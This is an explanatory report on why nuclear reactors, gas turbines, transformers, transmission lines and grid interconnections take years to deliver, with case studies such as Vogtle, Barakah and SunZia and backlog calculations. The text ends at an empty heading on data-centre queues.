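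Testing begins before the reactor is fuelled. Cold tests pressurise the cooling circuit to check for leaks, and hot tests run it at working temperature. According to World Nuclear News' *Second Taipingling unit begins supplying power* (2026), Taipingling 2 in southern China got its operating licence on 30 April 2026, had all its fuel by 3 May, started its first chain reaction on 25 June and began supplying the grid on 4 July. Those steps took only about nine weeks, but the reactor had finished its hot tests in July 2025, nine months before the licence. Its twin, Taipingling 1, took about 16 months to get from hot tests to a chain reaction, so even in China a reactor that looks nearly finished can be more than a year from producing power.

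| Reactor | First concrete | Grid connection | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vogtle 3, US | March 2013 | April 2023 | 121 |
| Vogtle 4, US | November 2013 | March 2024 | 123 |
| Barakah 1, UAE | July 2012 | August 2020 | about 97 |
| Barakah 2, UAE | April 2013 | September 2021 | 101 |
| Barakah 3, UAE | September 2014 | October 2022 | 97 |
| Barakah 4, UAE | July 2015 | March 2024 | 104 |
| Taipingling 1, China | 2019 | February 2026 | at least 73 |
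| Taipingling 2, China | 2020 | July 2026 | 66 to 78 |
| Changjiang 3, China | March 2021 | by 3 August 2026 | about 64 |
| Tianwan 7, China | May 2021 | October 2026 | about 65 |

The dates for Vogtle and for three of the Barakah units come from the World Nuclear Association's pages on *Vogtle 3*, *Vogtle 4*, *Barakah 2*, *Barakah 3* and *Barakah 4*. Those for the first Barakah unit come from Engineering News' *Barakah nuclear power plant, United Arab Emirates*. World Nuclear News covers the other Chinese reactors in *Third unit at Changjiang site commissioned* (2026), *New Chinese reactors reach start-up milestones* (2026) and *China's Tianwan 7 connected to the grid* (2026).

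Ritchie's *How long does it take to build a nuclear reactor?* puts the historical average at six to eight years, using IAEA data going back to the 1950s. Most recent Chinese reactors were therefore built a little faster than average, while Vogtle took much longer. Flamanville 3 in France took even longer than Vogtle. Rosatom Newsletter's *Nuclear Plants Improve Performance* gives 204 months for Flamanville 3 and 61 months for China's Zhangzhou 1, both of which joined the grid in 2024.

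### Why Vogtle took twice as long as a Chinese reactor

China has never stopped building reactors. IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) finds that 94% of the reactors started in the past decade were of Chinese or Russian design, and World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* (2026) credits China's short build times to standard designs built in series. A welder who finishes one reactor there can move to the next. Vogtle's owners had to assemble a nuclear workforce after what Echols calls 30 years of dormancy, in a strong economy where other projects were hiring from the same pool of workers.

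Crews at the Vogtle nuclear plant often had to redo work. Reuters Events' *Vogtle's troubles bring US nuclear challenge into focus* summarises a Department of Energy report in which 40–80% of components failed their tests at various periods, so crews had to find and fix the faults. Large prefabricated sections arrived late or incomplete. Westinghouse, the contractor, went bankrupt during the project, and the pandemic came later. The department advises finishing the design before construction starts.

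The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) denies that it caused unnecessary delay. *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons-Learned Report* (2024), the NRC's review of its own work, concedes that vague or overly strict acceptance criteria added time. It also reports that the NRC authorised operation about a week after the owner said all the required checks were complete, so the NRC didn't hold up a finished plant, even if it caused delays in the first five years.

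The UAE had no nuclear industry, yet it built Barakah about two years faster than Georgia built Vogtle. A Korean-led team used a design it had already been building in South Korea. Licensing still delayed the first unit. World Nuclear News' *UAE completes construction of Barakah 2* reports that construction of Barakah 1 ended in 2018 and that the unit received its operating licence in February 2020, so more than a year of the 97 months passed after the plant was built.

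Building several reactors on one site has sped up construction less than promoters suggest. At Barakah, unit 4 took seven months longer than unit 1 from first concrete to grid connection, although Saudi Gulf Projects' *UAE’s Barakah Nuclear Energy Plant Marks One Year of Full-Fleet Operations* (2025) reports a 40% reduction in cost, time and labour between the two units. The second reactor at Vogtle was also built no faster than the first.

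Experience did help with start-up. Barakah 1 took 35 weeks to go from its first chain reaction to commercial operation and Barakah 2 took 30, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Barakah*. Dates on the association's other pages give 22 weeks for unit 3 and 27 for unit 4. Vogtle 4 took 11 weeks, compared with 21 for Vogtle 3. The NRC also spent far fewer hours than planned inspecting Vogtle 4, after exceeding its estimate at Vogtle 3.

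The longer measure probably shows no gain partly because construction of the units overlapped. Work on Barakah 2 began nine months after work on Barakah 1, years before the builders could learn from the first unit's later stages. Starting later would have allowed more learning but delayed the electricity. The UAE connected four reactors in under four years, one about every 14 months, even though each took eight years or more to build. Once the first reactor is running, that rate matters more to a growing economy than the build time of any one reactor.

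### American licences and small reactors in late 2026

An executive order of May 2025 gave the NRC 18 months to decide on applications for new reactors. The agency has since met that deadline. In September 2026 it approved construction of a 300 MW reactor at Clinch River, Tennessee, 14 months after its review began, according to the NRC (2026). In November it issued the year's third construction permit for an advanced reactor, for Long Mott in Texas, where four small gas-cooled reactors will mainly supply steam to a Dow chemical plant. That review kept to its 18-month schedule, according to the agency's statement in Newsroom America's *NRC Issues First High-Temperature Gas-Cooled Reactor Construction Permit in Nearly 60 Years* (2026).

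This is about two and a half years less than Vogtle's four, but the difference overstates the time saved, because Vogtle's licence covered both construction and operation, whereas Clinch River and Long Mott each need a separate operating licence before they can load fuel. If that second review starts late or goes badly, a finished reactor could stand idle, as Barakah 1 did. Newsroom America's *NRC Approves Construction of Nation's First Small Modular Reactor* (2026) also mentions that Clinch River's owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, already had an early site permit from 2019, so part of the work predates the 14 months.

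No commercial small reactor of either kind is running in the US yet, so nobody knows how long they take to build there. Their makers expect factory production to shorten the site work. The first few will probably save little time on site, because the factories and crews will still be learning.

Large reactors may benefit sooner. Westinghouse has asked the NRC to update the AP1000's certification with the changes made during construction at Vogtle, according to an NRC presentation. The next buyer would then start from a design that has already been built. Ten of Vogtle 3's 15 years came after the first concrete was poured, so a finished design could easily save more time than a faster licence.

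### Which projects run late?

Bent Flyvbjerg, who has collected data on large projects for decades, argues that modular projects keep to plan better than one-off projects do. *How Big Things Get Done* (Flyvbjerg and Gardner, 2023) gives average cost overruns of 1% for solar farms, 13% for wind farms, 16% for fossil-fuel plants, 75% for dams and 120% for nuclear plants. Cost overruns usually come with delays, since a late project keeps paying its workers and lenders. *Should We Build More Large Dams?* (Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2014) found that 245 dams took 44% longer to build than planned, on average. The delay was far worse at Vogtle 3, a nuclear reactor that took ten years to build and, according to Fortune (2023), was seven years behind schedule.

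The explanation is that workers get good at installing the same panel after doing it thousands of times, and that factories make parts more reliably than construction sites do. The ranking fits this explanation, but some of the cases above don't.

Vogtle's builders planned to make large sections elsewhere and assemble them on site, but Fortune reports that this modular approach "did not pan out". Barakah's four reactors were identical, yet the last was no quicker to build than the first. Fossil-fuel plants have small overruns, even though a combined-cycle plant is one connected machine rather than a set of separate units. The turbine model used at Rabigh already had a fleet of more than 420 turbines.

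Dividing a plant into pieces is therefore not enough on its own. It helps if the builders have made the same pieces many times before, and it helps even more if one faulty piece can't stop the rest from working. A solar farm with a faulty row of panels loses only that row's output, while a reactor can't produce any power until every section is complete. By this reasoning, small reactors should do better than Vogtle only once their makers have built a fair number of them. A site with several small reactors can also run one while another is under repair.

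Solar's good record is also partly due to Flyvbjerg measuring overruns from the decision to build, because much of the delay in solar projects comes before that. SynMax counted over 470 American solar projects, totaling more than 36 GW, that were at one time due to start up in 2026. It expected only about 200 of them, totaling 21 GW, to start up that year.

### Data centres with their own power plants

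The shell of an American data centre takes 18 to 24 months to build (Lovely, 2026, *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?*). The average wait for power is four years, according to the property firm JLL, which Lovely cites. An owner who waits for the grid may therefore have an empty building for two years or more. Many owners have decided to generate their own electricity on site instead.

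The quickest way to build a power plant is to use small generators. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days and started it up on trailer-mounted gas generators while waiting for a larger grid connection. Owners also install rows of gas-burning piston engines, or small turbines derived from jet engines. Like solar panels, these come in many identical units, so the first can run while crews are still connecting the others. They usually burn more fuel per unit of electricity than a combined-cycle plant, but the extra cost is small for a company with billions of dollars of idle chips.

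Larger sites need larger turbines, and the wait for those can reach seven or eight years. A company that orders one today could easily receive it after the grid connection it was trying to avoid. The projects that succeed tend to have bought their turbines early. The investment firm Engine No. 1 reserved about 4 GW of gas turbines over three years, along with transformers and circuit breakers, before it had found a partner to build a plant. It then joined the oil company Chevron to supply Microsoft, which wants power by 2028. Argus Media reports that the early purchase was critical to meeting that date.

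Few buyers can do this, because turbines reserved for one project are unavailable to others. Foley & Lardner, a law firm, estimates that a 9.2 GW plant proposed for southern Ohio in February 2026 could need 24 to 30 heavy-duty turbines. The firm puts the world's manufacturing capacity at 60 to 70 GW a year, so the plant would take up about a seventh of a year's capacity.

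## Why do turbines and transformers take years to arrive?

Most of the wait for a large gas turbine or transformer passes before anyone starts making it. GE Vernova, one of the three dominant makers of large gas turbines, now needs about five years to deliver a new order, of which production probably takes only 12 to 18 months. Power transformers took about two and a half years to arrive on average in 2025, and most of that time was also spent waiting for production to start.

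### How long it takes to make one

A heavy gas turbine is built around a rotor, a steel shaft with discs that carry rows of blades. One supplier forges the rotor parts from large ingots, heat-treats them and checks them for hidden cracks. Another casts the blades that sit just behind the burners from nickel alloys that stay strong at very high temperatures. The turbine maker machines and balances the rotor, fits the blades and closes the casing around them.

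The Rabigh plant in Saudi Arabia gives a rough upper limit for how long it takes to make a turbine. Its first turbine fired two years after site preparation began. If the builders ordered the turbine after that work began, as seems likely, making, shipping and installing it took less than two years. That leaves perhaps 12 to 18 months for manufacture, including the forgings.

Better figures exist for transformers, because some date from when the queue was short. The US Department of Energy's *Large Power Transformers and the U.S. Electric Grid* (2012) found that in 2010 American factories delivered a large unit 5 to 12 months after the order, and foreign factories took 6 to 16 months. Those times include design and some queueing, so fabrication must have taken less. In the second quarter of 2025, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average lead time at 128 weeks (about 29 months) for power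 transformers and 144 weeks for generator step-up transformers, which connect power plants to the grid. Unless transformers have become much slower to make, at least 17 of those 29 months are spent in the queue or waiting for parts.

The same reasoning shows how little of a turbine maker's backlog is in the factory at any moment:

orders in production ≈ yearly output × fabrication cycle

If GE Vernova makes 20 GW of turbines a year and each turbine takes 12 to 18 months to build, it would have 20 to 30 GW in production at any time. It has 116 GW on its books, so work on at least 86 GW has not begun.

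### The turbine backlogs

GE Vernova's gas turbine backlog rose from 100 GW to 116 GW in the second quarter of 2026, and by then the company was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Siemens Energy had a backlog of nearly 70 GW and lead times of three years or more (Penrod, August 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). Mitsubishi, the third large maker, had a backlog of 35 GW for large-frame turbines (Penrod, 2026, *Mitsubishi’s large-frame gas turbine backlog reaches 35 GW*).

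The three order books total about 220 GW. Foley & Lardner estimates that the world's factories can make 60 to 70 GW of turbines a year, so the orders equal a little over three years of the whole industry's output. This is only a rough average, because GE Vernova's total includes slot reservations and smaller turbines, while Mitsubishi's covers only large machines.

Demand for gas turbines is still well above manufacturing capacity. In S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026), Javier Cavada, who runs Mitsubishi Power's business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, puts demand at more than 100 GW a year, up from an average of 30 GW in the decade before the pandemic. He says delivery times have reached five years. If the industry sells 100 GW a year and makes 65, the backlog grows by 35 GW, adding about half a year to the wait each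 year. The change has been largest in the American market, where manufacturers booked 51 GW of heavy-duty turbines in 2025, after averaging less than 10 GW a year for two decades, according to S&P Global.

Siemens Energy's wait of at least three years will probably grow, too. With a backlog of 70 GW, that wait implies output of at most 23 GW a year. At that rate, the 15 GW the company booked in a single quarter would take about eight months to build.

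The autumn results showed the same trend. GE Vernova's total backlog grew from $176 billion in July to $197 billion in October, and its third-quarter orders were 96% higher than a year before, according to Phillips (2026), in *GE Vernova Beats, Raises Guidance and Buys Trench Group*. Siemens Energy's backlog reached €164 billion at the end of its financial year, and its executives told analysts in November that high turbine demand could last until 2035, according to Penrod (2026), in *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*. These totals can't be used to estimate a turbine's lead time, because they also include other products and years of future services such as maintenance.

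In mid-2026, Argus Media reported waits of up to seven or eight years, which is longer than any of these backlogs would suggest. The longest waits may apply to particular models, or to buyers who want several machines at once. Five years is a better figure for an ordinary new order with GE Vernova.

### The queue arithmetic

GE Vernova (2026) expected its output to reach 20 GW a year in the third quarter of 2026 and 24 GW a year in 2028, and is working towards 30 GW a year in 2030. The table below shows how much of the 116 GW on the books at the end of June 2026 would remain at the end of each period. One column keeps output at 24 GW a year from 2028, and the other doubles it to 48 GW.

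| End of period | Left at 24 GW a year from 2028 | Left at 48 GW a year from 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 (18 months at 20 GW a year) | 86 GW | 86 GW |
| 2028 | 62 GW | 38 GW |
| 2029 | 38 GW | none after mid-October |
| 2030 | 14 GW | – |
| 2031 | none after July | – |

A customer who joined the queue in mid-2026 would therefore wait about 5.1 years, or about 4.8 years if output rises to 30 GW in 2030 as planned. Both waits end in 2031, when GE Vernova is offering delivery, so the published backlog and output figures almost completely explain the delivery date.

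Doubling output from 2028 would cut the wait by about a third, to 3.3 years. The saving is less than half because the extra capacity would not be available for the first 18 months. If the expansion took until 2030, with output at 24 GW a year in 2028 and 2029 and 48 GW a year after that, the wait would be 4.3 years.

The five-year wait assumes that every reservation becomes an order, but buyers could still drop out. In October 2025, GE Vernova had 62 GW under contract, split roughly evenly between signed orders and slot reservations, according to Utility Dive. If the split was still even in mid-2026, about 58 GW was firm. A new customer would get a turbine about seven months sooner if a quarter of the reserved capacity fell through, and would wait 2.7 years if no reservations became orders. The second case is very unlikely while demand is this strong, particularly when a place in the queue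 can cost $25 million, as it did for the Kentucky utilities.

New orders keep arriving after this customer's, and they determine how long later customers wait. GE Vernova's contracted total rose from 55 GW to 62 GW in the third quarter of 2025 (GE Vernova, 2025), and the company later reported 83 GW for the end of that year. The total more than doubled in the year to mid-2026, and the company expects at least 125 GW by the end of 2026. A buyer who signs then would still wait about 4.9 years, assuming the factories ship 24 GW in 2029 and 30 GW a year from 2030. Without that increase in output, the wait would be longer.

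That forecast implies slower growth. To add 9 GW in half a year while shipping 10 GW, GE Vernova needs about 19 GW of new contracts, or 38 GW a year. If contracts continued at that pace, the queue would grow by 14 GW a year with an annual output of 24 GW. Doubling output to 48 GW would shrink the queue by 10 GW a year.

### What the shortage has done to prices

Wood Mackenzie expects turbines to cost $600 per kilowatt by the end of 2027, up 195% from 2019, according to Developments Today's *A core piece of the power buildout is entering a supply squeeze*. At that price, a 500 MW machine would cost $300 million, compared with about $100 million in 2019. A Utility Dive article cites research by EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, in which average gas turbine prices rose from roughly $2,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt in six months. Those prices are far too high for the turbine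 alone, so they most likely cover a complete plant.

Manufacturers have been slow to raise output in response to these prices. GE Vernova plans to make 20% more in 2028 than in late 2026, although the price will have roughly tripled since 2019. In the meantime, turbines mainly go to the buyers willing to pay the high prices. GE Vernova's reservations had better prices and margins than its existing orders, according to the call transcript in StatementDog's *GE Vernova Inc (GEV) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. A full order book therefore suits the manufacturer, which can sell each new place in the queue for more than the last.

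### Transformers

Transformer lead times do not seem to have improved much since Wood Mackenzie's 2025 averages, judging by a rough estimate from GE Vernova's accounts. The company's electrification division, which makes transformers, switchgear and other grid equipment, had an equipment backlog of $42.2 billion in October 2026, according to Phillips. Its revenue that quarter was $3.9 billion, or $15.6 billion a year, so the backlog equals about 2.7 years of sales, or 141 weeks, which is close to Wood Mackenzie's figures. The wait may be longer, since some of the revenue comes from services.

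The backlog had grown by 60% in a year and revenue by 51%, so the ratio of backlog to revenue had hardly changed. Part of that growth came from GE Vernova's purchase of the transformer maker Prolec GE in early 2026, which raised the company's output without increasing the world's supply of transformers.

Large transformers are slow to make partly because the work has to pass through several specialised steps, each with its own shortages:

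- The core is a stack of thin sheets of electrical steel, a special grade that loses little energy when its magnetic field reverses. Few mills make it, and only one company does so in the US.
- Workers wind insulated copper conductor into coils, largely by hand, because most large units have their own design. It takes long practice to do this well, and a mistake may not show until the final tests.
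- Crews assemble the coils on the core and dry the insulation in a heated vacuum, which has a minimum time of its own, before they fill the tank with oil.
- Bushings carry the current through the wall of the tank without letting it jump to the metal. The factory usually buys them from another company.
- Every large unit must pass high-voltage tests in a test bay, a shielded hall with its own power supply. A unit that fails goes back for repair, then needs the bay again.

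The slowest step limits the output of the whole factory. If a factory can wind ten transformers a month, dry eight and test six, it ships six. Robots that doubled the speed of winding would leave output at six, and a second test bay would raise it only to eight, because the drying ovens would then be the limit.

Late parts can stop an otherwise efficient factory. The Department of Energy warned in 2012 that transformer deliveries, which normally took less than a year, could take more than 20 months if a manufacturer had trouble getting bushings or other key parts. That risk may be one reason GE Vernova agreed in October 2026 to buy Trench Group, whose products include bushings, for $9 billion. The deal, which should close in late 2027, could secure GE Vernova's supply, but competitors that now buy from Trench may worry about theirs.

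Other industries also need copper and electrical steel, according to POWER Magazine's *Cracking the Power Supply Chain Code*. In the article, Rafed Hossain of the software company Cognite argues that utilities make the shortage worse because their slow internal processes leave available equipment unused. He recommends standard parts, clear rules for substituting one part for another, and plans that reserve capacity for several years instead of one project at a time. Better planning could relieve some of the shortage without new factories. Standard designs would probably help most, because a transformer built for one site could then go to another that was ready for it.

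### Why manufacturers can't expand quickly

The turbine parts in shortest supply are rotor forgings and hot-section blades, according to two EPRI experts in POWER Magazine's *Gas Turbine Supply Chain Bottlenecks Could Reshape the Generation Mix in 2030*. Few companies can make the large forgings, and many of them already supply more than one turbine maker. If GE Vernova signs up a forging company that also supplies Siemens Energy, GE Vernova may build more turbines and Siemens Energy fewer, with little change in the total.

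Bringing in a supplier that has never made these parts takes longer. The turbine maker first has to qualify the supplier, which means checking that its parts are sound and that it can make them consistently. Qualification is hardest for blades made of a single metal crystal. The EPRI experts add that faults from an overstretched supplier often show up only once a part is in service, when they are hard to trace. Rushing qualification could therefore put bad blades into a fleet of new turbines. Better inspection may help, and EPRI has found faults early by vibrating parts and measuring how they resonate.

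Raw materials have been a smaller problem so far. The experts say nickel alloys and cobalt have become more expensive, partly because battery makers compete for them, but are generally available.

To protect the construction schedule, some manufacturers ship large turbines without rotors or blades, which crews install on site later. Builders can then set the casing on its foundation and connect pipes and cables around it while they wait for the missing parts. This helps only if that work was on the critical path, and the plant still can't run until all the parts arrive.

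Turbomachinery Magazine (2025) notes that a new assembly plant needs a site with enough trained workers nearby and an owner who believes the boom will last long enough to pay for it. Every supplier faces the same two conditions. Factories also need large lathes, presses, furnaces and balancing machines. Other manufacturers build many of these to order, which also takes time. A turbine maker can't double its output until its forging supplier does, and the forging supplier may be waiting for a press.

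Adding people and machines to existing plants is quicker. GE Vernova had already added hundreds of both by October 2025, according to Utility Dive. The main expansions that the large manufacturers have announced are:

| Company | Product | Expansion | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | Gas turbines | From 20 GW a year to 24, then 30 | 2028, then 2030 |
| Mitsubishi | Gas turbines | Twice the current capacity | – |
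| Siemens Energy | Transformers | 50% more capacity | By 2030 |
| Prolec GE (GE Vernova) | Transformers | About $300 million for plants in the US and Mexico | Spending peaks in 2026, for sales in 2028 |

GE Vernova's turbine plan and Siemens Energy's transformer plan would both increase output by 50% in about four years, or 11% a year. At that rate output doubles in about seven years. Manufacturers are limiting their expansion partly by choice, because they fear being left with idle factories, and Wood Mackenzie expects turbine orders to peak as early as 2026. The 11% rate therefore does not measure how fast these companies could expand if they were sure of their customers. Prolec's dates suggest that the physical limit is less severe, since roughly two years separate its peak spending from the sales that spending is meant to support.

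New competitors add some capacity. Italy's Ansaldo Energia has returned to the American gas turbine market (Patel 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*), and South Korea's Doosan Enerbility has entered it. They can help a buyer willing to take a less familiar machine. How much they add to the world's supply depends on whether they have spare forgings and blades or must compete with other manufacturers for the same ones.

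Buyers can also turn to smaller turbines, but these now have queues too. According to the EPRI experts, data centres compete with utilities for turbines of 30 to 100 MW, and orders for those under 20 MW reached a record in 2025. Turbines derived from jet engines share parts and factory space with the airline industry. Some utilities that need power by 2028 are keeping old plants open or modifying the turbines they already own. EPRI and a US government laboratory are studying upgrades that might raise output from existing units by 10% or more, which would add at least 50 MW to a 500 MW turbine without a new rotor.

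## Why do transmission lines and grid connections take so long?

A long transmission line in the US or Europe typically takes about ten years from first plans to operation, and only two to four of those years are spent on construction. A new American power plant starts running about five years after it applies for a grid connection. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2023 that grid projects take 5 to 15 years to plan, approve and complete, compared with 1 to 5 years for wind and solar farms, so a plant can easily be ready before the line that will connect it.

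### The life of a transmission line

Planners first work out where the grid will run short of capacity and choose the two ends of a new line. They then compare routes, trying to avoid homes, airfields, nature reserves and archaeological sites. The developer needs the right to use every piece of land on the route. On private land this usually means buying an easement, which allows towers and wires on land that the owner keeps. Many American states let a developer force an owner to sell an easement at a fair price, but generally only after the state has approved the line.

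A transmission line needs separate approval from each jurisdiction on its route. Cascabel Working Group's *SunZia Status*, a local group's page, lists three main permitting bodies for SunZia, the line from New Mexico to Arizona: a utility regulator in each state and the federal Bureau of Land Management (BLM). The BLM also had to work with 21 cooperating agencies, from an army missile range to the small city of Belen, according to Bureau of Land Management's *Record of Decision, SunZia Southwest Transmission Project Right-of-Way Amendment* (2023). Only 174 of the line's 550 miles cross BLM-managed land, but the BLM would not let construction start there until SunZia had permission for all the other land.

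With so many approvals, at least one is likely to be late even if each usually arrives on time. If a line needs ten approvals and each independently has a 90% chance of arriving on time, the chance that all ten do is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Rerouting the line to satisfy one agency may also force another to restart its review.

When a line serves several utilities, regulators also have to divide its cost among the utilities' customers, and states that the line only crosses may object to paying anything. SunZia avoided much of this argument because its users pay for it. Millar, in *New SunZia transmission line is a plus for reliability and affordability*, describes the "subscriber" arrangement that California's grid operator created for such lines to replace the usual charge on all its customers. Federal regulators approved the arrangement in 2024.

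Construction is comparatively simple. Crews build access roads, pour foundations, put up towers and string the wires, and several crews can work on different parts of the route at once. A direct-current line like SunZia also needs a converter station at each end. Engineers then energise the line and test its controls and protection before it carries full power.

### SunZia's 20 years

Utilities and developers in the Southwest conceived SunZia in 2006. They applied to use federal land in 2008 and hoped to start operating the line in 2013.

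| Stage | Dates | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| First plans to federal application | 2006 to June 2008 | about 2 years |
| Application to first federal approval | June 2008 to January 2015 | 6.5 years |
| Land grant, state applications and search for a better route | January 2015 to March 2020 | 5 years |
| Application for the new route to second federal approval | March 2020 to May 2023 | 3 years |
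| Last preparations | May to September 2023 | 4 months |
| Groundbreaking to full operation | September 2023 to June 2026 | 2 years 9 months |

The early delays came largely from a dispute within the federal government. The timeline in *U.S. Senator Martin Heinrich’s Work to Deliver on the Promise*, from his office, shows that the Department of Defense accepted the BLM's preferred route in 2011, on condition that part of it moved north. A year later the department withdrew its support because the line might interfere with missile tests at White Sands. The two sides settled in May 2014, after a study by an MIT laboratory, and SunZia agreed to bury five miles of the line. The White House had put the project on a list of seven for faster permitting in 2011, but this evidently did not prevent the dispute.

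Arizona approved the SunZia line in February 2016. SunZia's spokesman then expected New Mexico's approval to take 60 to 90 days, according to Recharge's *Arizona approves SunZia transmission project for renewable energy*. New Mexico's regulators unanimously rejected the route in September 2018. KJZZ's *New Mexico Regulators Reject Plans For $2B Power Lines* (2018) reports that they lacked enough information to judge its environmental effects.

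By then the developer had other reasons to change the route. Burying cable was expensive, some landowners had not agreed to the line, and the military was still worried about its test range. Another company was developing a power line farther north, which SunZia could follow part of the way. In March 2020 SunZia applied to move that section. The new route crossed a wildlife refuge beside existing lines, and conservation groups that had disliked the old route supported the change.

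The second federal review took 23 months from formal notice to decision, while the first had taken more than five years. The second was faster partly because it covered only the changes, and partly because the developer had settled the main disputes beforehand. The three periods for public comments and protests totaled about five months, so officials and consultants spent most of even this fast review on studies and drafting.

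Arizona approved the changes in November 2022 (pv magazine USA, *Regulatory approval for SunZia transmission paves the way*, 2022). By then, the developer had spent about $200 million over 16 years without putting up a tower (RTO Insider, *SunZia Transmission Project*, 2022). Opponents kept fighting the Arizona section in court after construction began. Nine months after groundbreaking, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the state's approval (Culp, *Arizona Court of Appeals Rules in Favor of ACC in SunZia*, 2024).

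Building and testing took about 14% of SunZia's 20 years. Permitting, which is often blamed for the remaining 17 years, explains only part of them. SunZia had federal approval from 2015 and chose to apply again in 2020. It also lacked a large customer until the developer Pattern Energy committed to a wind farm at its eastern end. If New Mexico had approved the line in 90 days, construction could perhaps have started around 2017, but only if lenders had been willing to finance a line with few committed users.

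### A Chinese line and a German one

China's Changji–Guquan line carries up to 12 GW over about 3,300 km, from Xinjiang in the far west to Anhui in the east. It runs at 1,100 kilovolts, about twice SunZia's voltage. The government approved it in December 2015, construction started the next month, and it began operating in September 2019.

Germany's SuedLink will carry 4 GW of mostly wind power about 700 km from north to south. Parliament passed a law declaring it necessary in 2013, with completion planned for 2022. Construction began in 2023, and its owners have since aimed to finish it by the end of 2028.

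| Line | Length | Before construction | Construction and start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| SunZia, US | 885 km | 17 years from first plans | 2 years 9 months |
| SuedLink, Germany | about 700 km | 10 years from the 2013 law | about 5 years (planned) |
| Changji–Guquan, China | about 3,300 km | 1 month from government approval | 3 years 8 months |

The middle column makes China look faster than it is, because it leaves out the years of planning before the government's approval. Construction times are easier to compare. The Chinese line took about a year longer to build than SunZia, though it is nearly four times as long. Its builders therefore worked faster per kilometre, but building SunZia at that pace would have shortened the 20-year project by less than two years.

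China builds transmission lines faster in large part because fewer parties can block them. National planners choose the lines, and the state-owned State Grid builds and runs them across most of the country, so it doesn't have to negotiate ownership with a separate utility in each province. Land belongs to the state or to village collectives, and local governments help clear the route and arrange compensation. Residents have much less power to stop a line than Americans or Germans do, so part of China's speed comes from giving their interests less weight.

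SuedLink had some of the same advantages. A single federal agency handles its approvals, and the companies building it are largely government-owned, but it still took ten years to reach construction. Many people along the route objected to tall pylons, and in 2015 parliament gave underground cables priority for such lines. The planners had to start again with new corridors, because the best route for buried cables differs from the best route for towers. Digging also takes longer than putting up towers, which explains most of the five years of construction. Giving one agency authority over the whole route would have helped SunZia with New Mexico's refusal, but it would not have removed local opposition.

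### What the queue is waiting for

Most new power plants connect to existing lines, but they still have to join an interconnection queue because a plant can overload equipment many miles away. The American process dates from 2003, when the grid had fewer, larger plants (Seel 2025, *Queued Up: Status and Drivers of Generator Interconnection Backlogs*).

The grid operator's engineers add the proposed plant to a computer model of the grid and calculate how much power would flow through each line and transformer. They repeat this with one important line or power plant out of service at a time, since the grid has to survive such failures. In other studies, they check whether circuit breakers could interrupt the larger currents of a short circuit, and whether voltages and generators would remain stable afterward. If something fails a check, the engineers design an upgrade and assign its cost.

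Each study's results depend on which other plants get built. Suppose a line has room for 300 MW, and three plants of 200 MW apply to connect one after another. The first fits, but the second needs a $60 million upgrade, which also makes enough room for the third. If the first plant then drops out, the second fits without the upgrade and the third needs it instead. The operator has to redo both studies, and the third developer, who had expected to pay nothing, now owes $60 million and may withdraw too.

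A cluster study assesses all three plants together and splits the cost of the upgrade, so each pays $20 million in this example. If one withdraws, the other two still need the upgrade and pay $30 million each. The operator then has to restudy the group, but doesn't have to study each applicant in turn. Large deposits and withdrawal penalties also discourage developers from applying with projects they may never build.

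The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states, adopted these changes in Order 2023. According to S&P Global (2026), FERC also used the order to set firmer deadlines and ask developers to show that their projects were ready.

### Have the reforms worked?

The wait to connect a new power plant to the grid has grown for two decades. Rand and colleagues found that the median time from connection request to operation was under two years for plants completed in 2008, three years in 2015 and nearly five in 2023. In the latest edition of their Berkeley Lab survey, which the American Public Power Association summarised in July 2026, the median for 2025 was more than five years in the regions with data. Well over three of those years passed before the developer signed an interconnection agreement, the contract that allows the plant to connect.

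Waits may now be getting shorter. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) gives a median wait of 4.8 years for plants that started operating in the first half of 2026, down from 5.5 years for those completed in 2025. The company's earlier figure for 2025 was 5.9 years, so a change of a few months may not mean much. Most of the 2026 plants must have applied before Order 2023, so the order can have affected only the later part of their wait.

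Withdrawals are better evidence because they respond sooner. Projects that left the queue in early 2026 had spent a median of 21 months in it, compared with 35 months for those that left in 2025. The median fell even though PJM, which runs the grid for 67 million people in the eastern US, removed 353 applications from 2022 and 2023 that had not moved to its new process. Developers seem to be learning earlier that a project won't work. But part of the fall could come from the large number of recent applicants, who cannot have waited long before withdrawing.

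The queues are also shorter. Active capacity in the queues nationwide fell from nearly 2,600 GW at the end of 2023 to 2,061 GW two years later, according to the American Public Power Association. S&P Global reports that California's queue halved in three years, from 363 GW to 182 GW. Four large regions signed agreements for record amounts of capacity in 2025.

PJM's first cluster under its new rules will be a better test. PJM began studying the cluster's 617 projects, which total 169 GW, on 28 September 2026 and designed the process to take one to two years, according to PJM Inside Lines' *Over 600 Projects Enter Phase 1 of PJM’s New Interconnection Process* (2026). If PJM meets that schedule, developers will get an agreement one to two years sooner than the recent national median.

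Faster studies may not produce electricity much sooner. PJM already has 49 GW of generation with signed agreements, but many of those projects have stalled, or are slowed by state permits and equipment shortages. Nationally, more than 40% of projects withdraw even after signing. The new cluster includes 81 GW of gas plants, more than the world's factories can supply with turbines in a year. When a gas turbine takes five years to arrive, a faster study saves time only if the developer was waiting for the result before ordering the turbine.

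Operators have also added shortcuts. Troutman Energy Report's *PJM Proposes Expedited Generator Interconnection Track* (2026) describes a fast track for up to ten large projects a year. Howland's *FERC approves MISO plan to speed legacy interconnection study process* (2026) reports that FERC has approved faster studies for about 125 GW of older applications in the Midwest that would otherwise have faced further delays. Many operators are also adopting automation and AI for the studies.

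### The queue for data centres

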